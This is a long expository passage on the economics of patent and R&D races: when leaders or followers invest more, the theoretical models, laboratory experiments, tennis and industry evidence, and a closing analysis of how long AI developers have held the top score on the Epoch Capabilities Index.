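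Epsilon-preemption and the discouragement effect also predict different behaviour before anyone is ahead and after a follower catches up. Under epsilon-preemption, a firm with a head start faces no competition. The discouragement effect predicts that players spend heavily while they are level, spend less once one of them is ahead, and spend heavily again if the follower draws level.

The outcomes of discouragement and withdrawal can be hard to tell apart in practice. A fixed cost of staying active can turn discouragement into withdrawal, as it did in the two-stage race with a fixed cost of 10 a year. Small steps have a similar effect on the result, although the follower never quite stops working. In the tug-of-war with quadratic costs, a three-step lead almost always wins, and if a player needs to get 300 steps ahead, that lead is only 1 percent of the distance.

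## Why followers sometimes try harder than leaders

In the tug-of-war, players earn nothing until the contest ends, must make their own progress, and know that the next step is possible. All three conditions help the leader. Other models relax one or more of them by letting a firm sell products while it does research, copy its rival, or learn from its rival's success that a step is possible. In some of these models, a firm works harder when it is behind.

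### A leader that already earns

In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum studied a long series of contests in which one firm sells the best product on the market and others try to replace it with a better one. She found that each leader soon loses its place to a more inventive challenger. The leader invests less than its challengers because it is still earning money from its old product, as in her 1983 model of a single race.

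Vickers solved a version in which the series never ends and every innovation brings the same profit. Suppose there is one challenger, the leader earns 80 a year, a hazard rate of $x$ costs $500x^2$ a year, and both firms discount the future at 10 percent. Being the leader is then worth 400 and being the challenger 200. The challenger chooses a hazard rate of 0.2, so it takes over after five years on average. The leader does no research, since another innovation would leave it with the same profit and the same challenger.

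This is the purest form of action-reaction, but it requires that a second innovation neither raises the leader's profit nor makes the leader harder to catch. If a firm earned more from being two steps ahead than one, the leader would have a reason to keep innovating. Rasmusen points out that the firm in front in Reinganum's model has no advantage in finding the next innovation, so it is an incumbent rather than a leader in the usual sense.

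### When a wide gap is more profitable

Vickers's own model lets the size of the difference between firms vary. The first case has a single patent and two firms that make the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce. The leader has the lower unit cost. The patent would reduce the winner's unit cost to 3 below the leader's present level. The price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and demand falls to zero at a price 30 above the leader's present cost.

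| Follower's initial extra cost | Winner of the patent | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Follower | 81 | 144 | 225 |
| 3 | Leader | 169 | 49 | 218 |
| 9 | Follower | 81 | 144 | 225 |
| 9 | Leader | 225 | 9 | 234 |

("Leader" and "follower" here refer to the firms' positions before the patent.)

When the initial gap is 3, the follower would pay up to 95 for the patent, the difference between 144 and 49. The leader would pay up to 88, so the follower outbids it. When the gap is 9, the follower would pay up to 135 and the leader up to 144, so the leader wins.

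The difference between the two firms' bids always equals the difference in their joint profit depending on who wins. The auction therefore goes to the firm whose victory gives the two firms the higher joint profit. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist outbids a newcomer for the same reason.

A win for the follower retires the most expensive technology in the industry, which raises joint profit. A win for the leader keeps the price higher and shifts more of the output to the cheapest technology. If $A$ is the price at which demand disappears, $k$ the leader's present unit cost, $b$ the follower's extra cost and $s$ the saving from the patent, the follower has more to gain when

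$$2(A-k)>5b+8s,$$

provided that both firms would stay in the market whoever won. Small gaps and small innovations therefore favour the follower. If the innovation is so large that either winner would have the market to itself, the two firms have equal incentives.

Tougher competition favours the leader. If the firms compete on price, the one with the lower cost can charge just under its rival's cost and take every customer. With the initial gap of 3, the leader would now gain 162 from the patent and the follower only 90. Similar firms compete away most of their profits, while a firm with a large advantage can charge well above its costs.

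In the full model, firms compete for a sequence of patents, each for a better technology than the last, and the winner of each patent takes the lead however far behind it was. Vickers proved that if joint profit is always higher when the gap is narrower, the follower wins every auction, so the lead alternates. The proof works backwards from the last patent. Whoever wins the current patent will lose the next one, so after the next auction the firms will hold the same pair of technologies whichever wins now. The current auction therefore affects only their profits in the meantime and the price of the next patent. A win for the follower raises their joint profit and lowers that price.

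If the follower always earns nothing, as it does under pure price competition, the leader wins every auction. But if the follower earns something, the leader may lose an auction even when a wide gap raises the two firms' joint profit. A follower with very old technology loses little by giving it up, so it will bid more for each later patent, and the leader has to pay more to stay ahead.

Vickers conjectured that fierce competition today may therefore produce one dominant firm later, while milder competition produces a changing lead and falling prices. But Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987), in *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, give conditions for both patterns in a market where firms compete on price but sell products of different quality. Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, extends Vickers's model to innovations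 too small to put the winner in front, and finds that the leader may strengthen its position or gradually lose it.

### Profits against the cost of fighting

Rasmusen's model removes the effect of joint profit by keeping the firms' total earnings constant. A firm can be ahead, level or behind, and moves at most one position per period.

Suppose two periods remain. At the end, a player that is ahead receives 80, a player that is behind receives nothing, and level players receive 40 each. If a player spends $a$ and its rival spends $b$, its chance of improving its position is

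$$\frac14+\frac{\sqrt a-\sqrt b}{20}.$$

In the last period, the leader and the follower each spend 1, because each has 40 at stake. Level players each spend 4, because each could gain 40 or lose 40. At the start of that period, being ahead is worth 69, being level 36 and being behind 9.

In the preceding period, the leader therefore stands to lose 33 while the follower stands to gain only 27, so the leader spends 0.68 and the follower 0.46. As in the tug-of-war, a success for the follower leads to an expensive fight that a success for the leader would avoid. Rasmusen abandoned the paper and marked a crucial step in the proof for longer contests as flawed, but the two-period result does not depend on that step.

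A modest profit from being level can reverse this. If level players each earned an extra 5 at the start of the last period, the leader would be defending 28 and the follower would be trying to gain 32, so the follower would spend 0.64 and the leader 0.49. Any extra profit above 3 each would make the follower try harder than the leader.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) combined the two effects in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*. They found that the gap tends to move in the direction that increases the firms' joint payoff, which is their joint profit minus their spending on effort. If a wider gap would add more to the leader's payoff than it would take from the follower's, the leader has more at stake and works harder. In the tug-of-war, the leader's greater effort is due entirely to effort costs.

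But even a full account of profits and costs may not show which pattern will occur. Effort costs influence how the gap between the firms tends to change, and the expected path of the gap influences at what gaps they make an effort. Budd and colleagues found in simulations that this feedback can reinforce itself, so that in some equilibria the follower works harder even though every other effect favours the leader.

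### Catching up one step at a time

A single success takes the follower past the leader in both Reinganum's and Vickers's models. Rasmusen shows that if one success could take a player from behind to ahead, the leader and the follower would work equally hard, and as hard as if they were level. The leader could no longer benefit from keeping its rival out of an expensive level contest.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) assumes instead that a follower must draw level before it can compete for the lead. A small example to illustrate the effect uses the same discount rate, research costs and leader's profit of 80 as the first example. Level firms earn 20 each, the follower earns nothing, and the lead can never exceed one step.

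The follower now chooses a hazard rate of 0.13 instead of 0.20, because success would only bring it level with the leader. The leader still makes no effort, but only because the example doesn't allow a longer lead. Firms that are level try hardest, at 0.26 each, because one more success would raise a firm's profit from 20 to 80.

How much the follower gains by drawing level depends on how intensely level firms compete. If level firms earned 40 each, the follower would raise its hazard rate to 0.16, and level firms would lower theirs to 0.20. If they earned nothing, the follower's rate would fall to 0.10 and theirs would rise to 0.31. In this small example, more intense competition slows the advance of the best technology. Aghion and colleagues found the opposite in almost every case of their fuller model, because firms innovate more to escape competition.

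Catching up often costs less than leading because the follower can copy what the leader has already done. To model this, suppose the follower also has some hazard rate of catching up by imitation, at no cost.

| Rate of catching up by imitation, per year | Follower's own research rate | Research rate of each level firm | Share of time level | Advances in the best technology per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
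| 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 58% | 15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 97% | 6 |

Moderate imitation speeds up progress because it keeps the firms level more of the time. Firms work hardest when they are level, and a success by either one then advances the best technology. If imitation is very easy, they are nearly always level, but a lead lasts so briefly that neither bothers to seek one. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, too, a little imitation almost always increases growth and too much reduces it.

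Imitation therefore keeps a race close without making the follower try harder. As imitation gets easier, the follower in the table catches up faster but does less research of its own. An observer who saw only the shrinking gap could easily mistake the faster catch-up for greater effort. Copying alone never puts the follower in front, because there is nothing left to copy once the firms are level.

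### Learning that a step is possible

A follower can also learn from a rival's success without copying the method, since the success proves that the step is possible. In the two-stage race that Dosis and Muthoo study, the firms don't know at first whether the project is feasible. If it is, a firm working at full effort completes its current stage with probability $p$ in each period, at a cost of $c$. Each failure makes both firms more pessimistic, but once either firm succeeds, both know that the project is feasible.

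The success also puts the other firm a stage behind. The follower stays in the race only if the prize exceeds

$$\bar v=\frac{2c}{p(2-p)}+\frac{2c}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first term is the prize at which two firms in the final stage would just break even. The second term is the extra prize needed to make catching up worthwhile, and it contains $p(1-p)$ because the follower draws level only if it succeeds in a period when the leader fails.

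Suppose $c$ is 1 and $p$ is 20 percent, which gives a cutoff of about 18.1. The prize is 20, and the project initially has a two-in-three chance of being feasible. If both firms work at full effort for two periods and fail, that chance falls to 45 percent. Each firm then cuts its effort to about 46 percent of the maximum, partly because it would rather the other firm paid to find out whether the project is feasible.

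If one firm completes the first stage, both firms go to full effort, so the follower more than doubles its effort after falling behind. We can't tell from the model whether the follower would want to work harder than the leader, because both are at the maximum. With a prize of 18, just below the cutoff, the follower would quit instead, even though it would have learned the same thing about the project.

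The smaller prize can also keep firms searching longer before anyone has succeeded. With a prize of 20, a firm searching alone gives up when the chance that the project is feasible falls below 43 percent, but with a prize of 18 it continues until the chance falls below 38 percent. As in the earlier two-stage race with a prize just below 7, being alone in the final stage more than makes up for the lower reward.

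An easier project doesn't always help the follower either. The cutoff falls to about 10.7 if the chance of success is 50 percent, but rises to about 24 if it is 90 percent, because the leader will then usually finish before the follower can catch up.

Dosis and Muthoo cite high-temperature superconductors as a real example. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that carried current without resistance at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible. After another team presented a material that worked at about 90 kelvin, hundreds of scientists rushed to join the search. The timing suggests that the news mattered, though the discoveries also gave scientists materials to build on and showed them how much fame they could win.

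### Choosing a long shot

A follower can also try to overtake by taking more risk. In Liu's model, the follower never chooses the steady line of research, because the leader could then advance at the same pace. The follower would pay for research and remain just as far behind, with no chance of making the discovery.

How far behind can it fall before it quits? Let $\lambda$ be the leader's hazard rate of discovery, and measure progress in years of steady work. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the risky line's progress over one year. When the two lines are equally fast on average, Liu's equations imply that the follower quits at a gap of

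$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(r+\lambda)}}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\frac{\phi+\sqrt{\phi^2+8}}{4}\right),\qquad \phi=\frac{\lambda V}{c}.$$

Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 20 a year, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and there is no discounting. If $\sigma$ is half a year's work, the follower stays in the race until it is about six months behind. Doubling the prize extends this to about ten months. With the original prize and $\sigma$ equal to a tenth of a year's work, the follower quits when it is about five weeks behind.

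The leader usually wants to avoid risk, since it has more to lose from a setback than to gain from a longer lead. In this example, it prefers the steady line when its lead is small, even if the risky one is up to about 14 percent faster on average. But if the risky line is at all faster, the leader switches to it when the follower is close to quitting, because a little luck would then end the competition. If the risky line is more than about 14 percent faster, both firms always choose it.

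Liu notes that Anderson and Cabral (2007) studied a related contest in which neither player can drop out and each chooses how much risk to take but not its average speed.

A dominant leader may also change what kind of innovation smaller firms attempt. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* argues that greater dominance by one firm encourages radical innovation, much as a more valuable patent would, but reduces incremental innovation, partly because small improvements become worth less to its smaller rivals.

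A follower can take more risk than the leader without making more effort. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely to gamble, but the leader invests more. The follower's gamble may change who leads without producing an action-reaction pattern in effort.

A prize for second place can keep the follower in the race without a gamble. Suppose the costs and hazard rate are the same, and a sponsor with 100 to spend splits it almost equally between winner and loser. The follower then expects about 25 a year from staying, more than the 20 it pays, so it never quits. Liu finds that giving the winner everything is the best way to keep the follower in only when the sponsor can't afford such a split.

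The table sets out which pattern each force favours and when it stops working.

| Force | Pattern it favours | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The leader already earns from its existing product | Action-reaction | Another step would raise the leader's profit or make it harder to catch |
| Joint profit is higher with a narrow gap | Action-reaction | The firms compete fiercely on price, or the gap is already wide |
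| Joint profit is higher with a wide gap | Increasing dominance | Outbidding a follower with old technology becomes too expensive |
| Level firms fight hardest | Increasing dominance | Being level is profitable enough, or one success takes the follower past the leader |
| Imitation is cheaper than discovery | A close race, often with less effort from the follower | The follower cannot copy the leader's work |
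| A rival's success proves that the step is possible | The follower stays and may increase its effort | The prize is below the cutoff, or everybody already knew |
| The follower can choose a long shot | The follower stays and sometimes overtakes | The gap is too wide, or the risky line varies too little |

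## Evidence from laboratory races, sport and industry

In a real industry, several of these forces usually operate at once, and outsiders can seldom measure any of them. Laboratory races test the theory most directly because experimenters can set the prize, the costs and the size of the lead, then observe how people respond. However, the players are mostly students competing for a few dollars. Sport and industry have larger stakes, but the leader is often the better competitor, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lead itself.

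### How far behind is too far

Kassab and Xie tested a version of the third 1983 model, in which a firm can do nothing, take one step or sprint, and learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Each of their 94 subjects played ten two-player races to 16 steps, for a prize of 20. One step cost 0.2 and a sprint of two steps cost 0.8. Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a head start of two or four steps. In half the races, both players also started eight steps closer to the finish. Kassab and Xie added a spillover, so whenever both players invested in the same round, each moved forward one extra step.

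The prediction, which is close to Proposition 3, is that tied players sprint, while a player two or more steps behind quits and leaves the rival to finish at the slow pace. The subjects were much slower to give up than predicted.

| Gap at the start of a round | Follower invests nothing | Follower sprints | Leader sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 steps | 33% | 47% | 44% |
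| 4 steps | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Nearly half of the followers still invested when they were four steps behind, a quarter of the full course. At gaps of five steps or more, followers invested nothing about 94 percent of the time.

Few of the persistent followers caught up, because the leaders kept competing too. Assuming the two players chose independently, a two-step gap narrowed in about 17 percent of rounds and widened in about 34 percent. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of their races. The chance of winning was therefore worth only about 1 to a player who started behind, and a single sprint cost 0.8. The leader nearly always won, although the subjects didn't behave as epsilon-preemption predicts.

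On average, effort was highest among level players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. In the longer races, the averages were 1.65, 1.47 and 0.84 steps per round. The ranking was the same in the tug-of-war, though the average for followers includes both players who were one step behind and still competing and players who were far behind and had quit.

With practice, followers also became more willing to quit. In sessions that began with the short races, their average effort fell from 0.97 to 0.59 when they moved to the long ones. In sessions that began with the long races, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95 when they moved to the short ones. Because effort fell in both orders, learning explains the decline better than race length does.

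In long races where one player started two steps ahead, competition reduced the pair's joint payoff to 20 percent below the best possible, although the theory predicted no loss. Pairs that started level lost 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent. One player often pulled ahead by chance or because the rival had a slow round, and the competition then eased.

### Leaders that did not work harder

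An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's multistage race. Effort affected each player's chance of winning a round, and the first player to win ten rounds took the prize. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

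Tied players invested more near the end, as the theory predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the result for tied players may have had little to do with the tie.

The subjects' limited budgets make this experiment harder to interpret. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) point out in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* that a subject with a budget must also decide how to spread it over the rounds. A leader who spends little may be saving money for a later round, even if the current round matters more to the leader than to the follower.

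*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), reports an experiment on races with no finish line, in which subjects competed for a series of prizes over an indefinite period. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one of them becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. The subjects' strategies were much less sensitive to the parameters than the theory predicts. In most versions of the experiment, the race tended towards an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when the rivals were close.

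This pattern seems to support the tug-of-war model, in which rivals also fight hardest when they are level. But in an earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), Breitmoser and colleagues explained it with quantal response, a model in which players usually choose better options over worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and allow for similar mistakes by their rival. They did not need to assume that people try harder just to beat a close rival.

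Aghion and three colleagues also tested step-by-step competition in a laboratory experiment, published in 2018. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, more intense competition between level firms made those firms invest more and followers invest less. The small step-by-step example with one possible lead gives the same result.

### Best-of-three contests

The prediction from the discouragement effect is sharper in a best-of-three contest, because the follower's effort should drop immediately after the first loss. Mago and colleagues had 108 students play 20 contests each, against a new opponent each time. In the basic version, the prize was 100 and a player's chance of winning a round equalled their share of the total effort. The rules were the same as in Konrad's lottery, except that the prize was ten times as large.

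| Round and player | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| First round, each player | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Second round, leader | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Second round, follower | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Third round, winner of the second | 25.0 | 33.2 |
| Third round, loser of the second | 25.0 | 31.7 |

The leader spent more than the follower in the second round, as predicted, but the difference was about half as large as predicted. The leader spent twice the predicted amount and the follower five times. After losing the first round, the average follower spent slightly more rather than less. The contest ended in two rounds 61 percent of the time. The predicted rate was 75 percent, and coin tosses would give 50 percent.

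Leaders might spend more only because winning boosts their confidence. To test this, Mago and colleagues ran a version in which the leader and the follower had equal incentives in the second round. They did this by reducing the influence of effort on the outcome and adding a prize of 25 for each round. Leaders spent 24.4 on average in the second round and followers 23.3, a difference small enough to be chance. Players also spent similar amounts in the third round, regardless of who had won the second. The extra effort by leaders in the basic version therefore seems to come from incentives.

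In another version, they kept the strong influence of effort and added the same prize of 25 per round. Average total effort rose from 61 to 76. This supports the prediction that round prizes keep players fighting, but the contests did not become significantly longer.

The discouragement effect should be at least as strong with more players. In *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, Zou and Cai recruited 120 people for contests with three or six players. The first player to win two rounds received 1,000 tokens. When the highest effort always won, players who had lost the first round should have spent nothing in the second, but they spent an average of 254 tokens in groups of three and 156 in groups of six. The leaders should have won with a single token, but they spent an average of 344 in groups of three and 509 in groups of six.

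Early leads still helped, though followers made the leader keep competing. In the lottery version, the winner of the first round won the contest 71 percent of the time in groups of three and 69 percent in groups of six. If every round had been a fair draw, those figures would have been 63 and 46 percent, so the advantage was greater in the larger groups.

### A tug-of-war in the laboratory

A tug-of-war gives people less reason to keep competing, because a player who is behind must undo the rival's lead before making any progress. In theory, equal players who start level under the all-pay rule compete only in the first round, and then the loser gives up. Deck and Sheremeta (2018), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, found that subjects often bid less than predicted in the first round and more than predicted afterwards. Bids also tended to rise the longer the contest lasted.

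Deck and Sheremeta then varied the prize, the players' impatience and the lead needed to win. They chose changes that should all have reduced bidding equally, but requiring a larger lead reduced it the most. The 2015 version, *Tug-of-War in the Laboratory*, describes this as a stronger form of discouragement. People seem to dislike a long contest more than the theory predicts, but falling behind once a contest has begun discourages them less than it predicts.

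### Why laboratory followers spend so much

Inexperience explains some of the overspending. In Mago and colleagues' experiment, effort fell with practice but was still well above the prediction in the last five of the 20 contests. By Zou and Cai's count, Zizzo's subjects played only two races, so they had little chance to learn. Mistakes also cost subjects little. In the basic best-of-three contest, the average player lost 11 francs instead of earning 18, a difference of a little over a dollar, and Mago and colleagues paid each subject for only two of the contests.

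Mistakes push followers' spending up more than down, because a follower who should spend 4.7 out of a possible 100 has far more room to overspend than to underspend. When a follower should spend nothing, every mistake is overspending. Quantal response allows for this asymmetry, which would make followers look too persistent even if they understood their position fairly well.

People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. Mago and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half of the subjects spent money to win a contest with no prize. To see how much this could explain, suppose winning a round is worth an extra 30 to a player in the basic best-of-three contest. The predicted effort is then about 22 in the first round and 32 in the third, almost exactly what the subjects spent. In the second round, however, the predictions are 23 for the leader and 15 for the follower, but they spent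 28.5 and 23.5.

Enjoyment of winning is therefore consistent with effort in the rounds where the players are level, but it explains only part of the follower's effort. It fits the data less well in the version where luck matters more. There, an extra 30 for winning each round would raise predicted effort in the deciding round to about 15, while subjects spent about 25.

A desire to finish ahead of the opponent, whatever the cost, could also raise spending. In a single-round lottery, players who care only about doing better than their opponent spend twice the usual prediction. That would be 50 in the deciding round, far more than the roughly 32 that subjects spent.

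Mago and colleagues also suggest that people overestimate small chances and find it hard to write off what they have already spent. The first is the more promising explanation for followers, because their chances are small. The evidence for the second is that subjects who had spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third, but this would happen anyway if some people simply spend more in every round. Average spending per contest in the basic version ranged from 11 for one subject to 128 for another.

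In a war of attrition, both players keep paying until one gives up and the other takes the prize. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that subjects gave up too early in these contests, although they overspent in ordinary all-pay auctions. A general love of winning doesn't explain both results, because it should have kept subjects in the wars of attrition too.

A firm that reviews a project every few months is in some ways closer to the war of attrition, so followers in industry might quit sooner than the best-of-three results suggest. But Kassab and Xie's followers also decided one round at a time, and they stayed too long. The most plausible explanation so far seems to be that followers persist because they make mistakes under unfamiliar rules and, to some extent, enjoy winning, but no experiment has separated all of these causes.

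### Tennis and the problem of ability

Professional athletes know their game well and play for large prizes, but a tennis player who wins the first set is also more likely to be the better player, and so more likely to win the second set even if being ahead has no effect. If the stronger player wins each set with a probability of 70 percent, regardless of the score, 58 percent of best-of-three matches end in two sets, compared with 50 percent when the players are equal.

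Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to select matches between equally skilled players. They found that these matches were more likely to end in two sets than in three, but that each player was equally likely to win a third set. The discouragement effect predicts this, since both players have the same incentives again at one set all.

The odds reflect only what bettors know before the match. Suppose they are even, but one player is in better form that day and has a 70 percent chance of winning each set. The match will again end in two sets 58 percent of the time, even if neither player changes effort. The difference in form can't be detected from the third set either, because at one set all the player in better form is equally likely to have won either set, so the winner of the second still has an even chance in the third. The tennis results therefore support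 the discouragement effect without ruling out hidden differences in ability.

Tennis Abstract, a statistics site, describes the same ambiguity in its figures for 2014. If sets were independent, 44 percent of tour-level matches should have gone to a third set, over a fifth more than did. The site offers two possible explanations: winning a set helps a player win the next one, and the gap between players on the day is often wider than their records suggest.

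A better test uses leads that don't depend on ability. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Does Success Breed Success?*, used tennis shots that landed very close to the line, where small differences in the bounce decide who wins the point almost at random. Winning such a point increased men's chance of winning the next one, but they found no such effect among women. The result for men shows that position itself can matter. It fits the prediction that leaders have more to gain from the next success, but it doesn't prove that incentives are the cause.

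### What a first win tells the players

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, used a similar method to look for the cause. They paired 438 students by ability and had them compete in best-of-three contests for $20. Players typed strings of characters backwards. Each second of work cost them half a cent, or $3 for a full ten-minute round, and they could stop at any time. A random draw, weighted by how much each player had typed, decided each round, so Descamps and colleagues could compare winners and losers who had the same chance of winning.

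Winning the first round raised a player's chance of winning the second by about 20 percentage points. The researchers then changed the contest to remove possible causes of this effect one at a time.

| Version of the contest | Did a first win help in the second round? |
|---|---|
| Standard best of three | Yes |
| A die decides the first round, so a win says nothing about ability | No evidence that it did |
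| A die decides the third round, so no costly fight lies ahead | Yes |
| A die decides the third round, and players see the full results of the first | No |

Descamps and colleagues found an effect only where winning gave players new information about who was stronger. In the second version, both players had already seen the full results, so being told who had won added no information, and the effect disappeared. The discouragement effect should still have appeared there, since the loser of the first round still faced a costly third one. Counting only the money, the leader could have had up to $13 to gain from the second round and the follower as little as $7.

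This may be consistent with Mago and colleagues' finding that leaders spent more because of their incentives. Their subjects chose a number rather than performing a task, so winning was not evidence of ability. The incentive effect they found was also small, about 5 on a prize of 100, and Descamps and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size with between 104 and 116 participants in each version.

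Research is more like the typing task, because firms rarely know exactly how good their rivals are. A firm that loses the first stage may slow down both because of the competition still ahead and because it has learned that its team or approach is weaker. Models of preemption and discouragement with known abilities leave out this learning, although the two causes would look much the same in practice.

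### Followers that leave no trace

A firm that abandons a project often leaves no patent, product or announcement. Suppose 100 firms fall behind, 80 quit quietly, and 10 of the remaining 20 catch up. An observer who sees only the surviving projects will conclude that half of followers catch up, when the true figure is one in ten. The problem is worst where epsilon-preemption works perfectly, because the follower may never start, and the race then looks like a single firm working alone.

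Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, partly got around this problem by identifying races from rival patent filings, so their data include the losers. They conclude that patent races are common, especially in information technology. To separate the effect of winning from differences between firms, they used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost.

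Winners went on to do more follow-on innovation than losers, and their later research was closer to the subject of the patent. This somewhat supports increasing dominance from one race to the next. It doesn't show how followers behave during a race, though, because the data include only losers that stayed in long enough to file, so followers that quit at the first sign of a rival are still missing.

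### Disk drives, computers and drugs

Other industry studies follow firms through repeated improvements. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of disk drives between 1971 and 1988, when they competed to store data more densely. He found that the firms behind the leader were the most likely to innovate. On the face of it, this is action-reaction and hard to reconcile with a theory in which followers give up.

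But followers can innovate more often without reacting to the leader. Suppose two equally able firms each bring out a better drive every two years, one in odd years and the other in even years. The follower is then always the next to innovate, and the lead changes every year, even though neither firm reacts to the other. Followers may also find it easier to improve because they can copy. To show that a firm tries harder when it is behind, researchers would need to measure its research effort as well as its products.

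A disk drive maker with the second-best drive could still sell it and hope to lead in the next generation, so these firms were also not competing for a single prize. Khanna's *Racing Behavior* (1995) likewise concerns the continuing evolution of high-end computers rather than a race to one patent. The natural monopoly condition may well fail in such industries, so a follower that keeps going doesn't contradict the preemption models.

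Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, used unusually good data on effort from individual research programmes inside ten large drug companies. Rivals' investments should move in opposite directions if followers withdraw when a rival pulls ahead, and rise together if followers fight back. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' investments. Differences in the firms' capabilities, the cost of changing plans and new scientific opportunities explained more of what each firm spent.

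They also found signs that rivals' research made a firm's own more productive. A drug company can learn from a competitor's results and still make money from a similar drug, so it has less reason to quit when it falls behind. The weak correlation is fair evidence against a strong race in these programmes, but drug discovery gives followers several advantages that the basic race model excludes.

The best-known evidence on whole industries comes from *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues. They compared the patents of British firms between 1973 and 1994 with how competitive their industries were, as measured by profit margins. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, in an inverted U. They attribute the rise to firms level with their rivals trying to escape competition, and the fall to followers with little to gain from catching up.

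Two further results fit the step-by-step explanation. The technological gap between firms was wider on average in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper where firms were technologically close. As in the 2018 experiment, tougher competition seems to encourage level firms to innovate and discourage followers. But patents averaged over an industry can't show whether a particular follower quit, kept pace or overtook, and successful innovation may itself change the profit margins used to measure competition.

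## How long leads at the AI frontier have lasted

AI is a useful case for testing models of patent races, because developers release new systems every few months and outsiders can give them all the same tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 such tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In July 2026, it listed how long each top-scoring AI model had led. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models had led since GPT-4, and their median lead was about seven weeks.

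Some of these changes came from very small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and it recalculates old scores when it adds models or tests. In the July list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After a later update, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, although the margin of error on each score is about 3 points. If a new leader had to score at least one point higher than the old one, OpenAI's first lead would have lasted 15 months instead of 12, and Fable 5 would not have taken the lead.

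### Leading models and leading developers

The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a developer can stay in front for much longer by replacing its own best model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since early 2024. In the updated scores, however, 8 of the 17 changes were OpenAI overtaking itself. Grouping the scores by developer gives the following leads.

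| Leading developer | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | at least 54 |

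OpenAI led for 86 percent of the time between GPT-4's release and June 9, 2026. From September 2024 on, Google interrupted OpenAI's lead twice, for a total of 39 days. That looks more like a lasting lead with short breaks than one that regularly alternates. Anthropic led in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data.

### Releases that take turns

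A change at the top of a public ranking doesn't necessarily mean that one developer has overtaken another. Suppose laboratories A and B improve at the same steady rate, and A is always a month ahead internally. Each releases its latest model every four months, with B's releases midway between A's. Measured in months of work, B's internal level in month 6 is 6 and A's is 7, but the public sees only released models.

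| Month | New release | A's public level | B's public level | Public leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 5 | 2 | A, by 3 |
| 6 | B | 5 | 6 | B, by 1 |
| 8 | A | 9 | 6 | A, by 3 |
| 10 | B | 9 | 10 | B, by 1 |

The public lead changes hands every two months, although A is ahead throughout, so there is no leapfrogging in the theory's sense. B takes the public lead whenever its true lag is shorter than the time since A's last release. With this schedule, B would never take the public lead if A were more than two months ahead.

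The size of each public lead is more informative than the number of times the lead changes. A is ahead by three months of work half the time and behind by one month the other half, so its average public lead is one month, which is also its true lead. The two averages match only if both laboratories release equally often. If B released a model every month and A still released one every four, B would appear to be half a month ahead on average.

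Both of Google's leads may have been of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in spring 2025, until OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, though the released version may have been better than the announced one. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days, until OpenAI released a model that scored nearly 5 points more than its own previous best. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points is about four months of progress. OpenAI had probably made most of that progress before Google took the lead.

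Developers can also use a better model privately before they release it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner companies were using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, when OpenAI led the ECI, so Anthropic may have taken the lead some weeks before the public scores changed.

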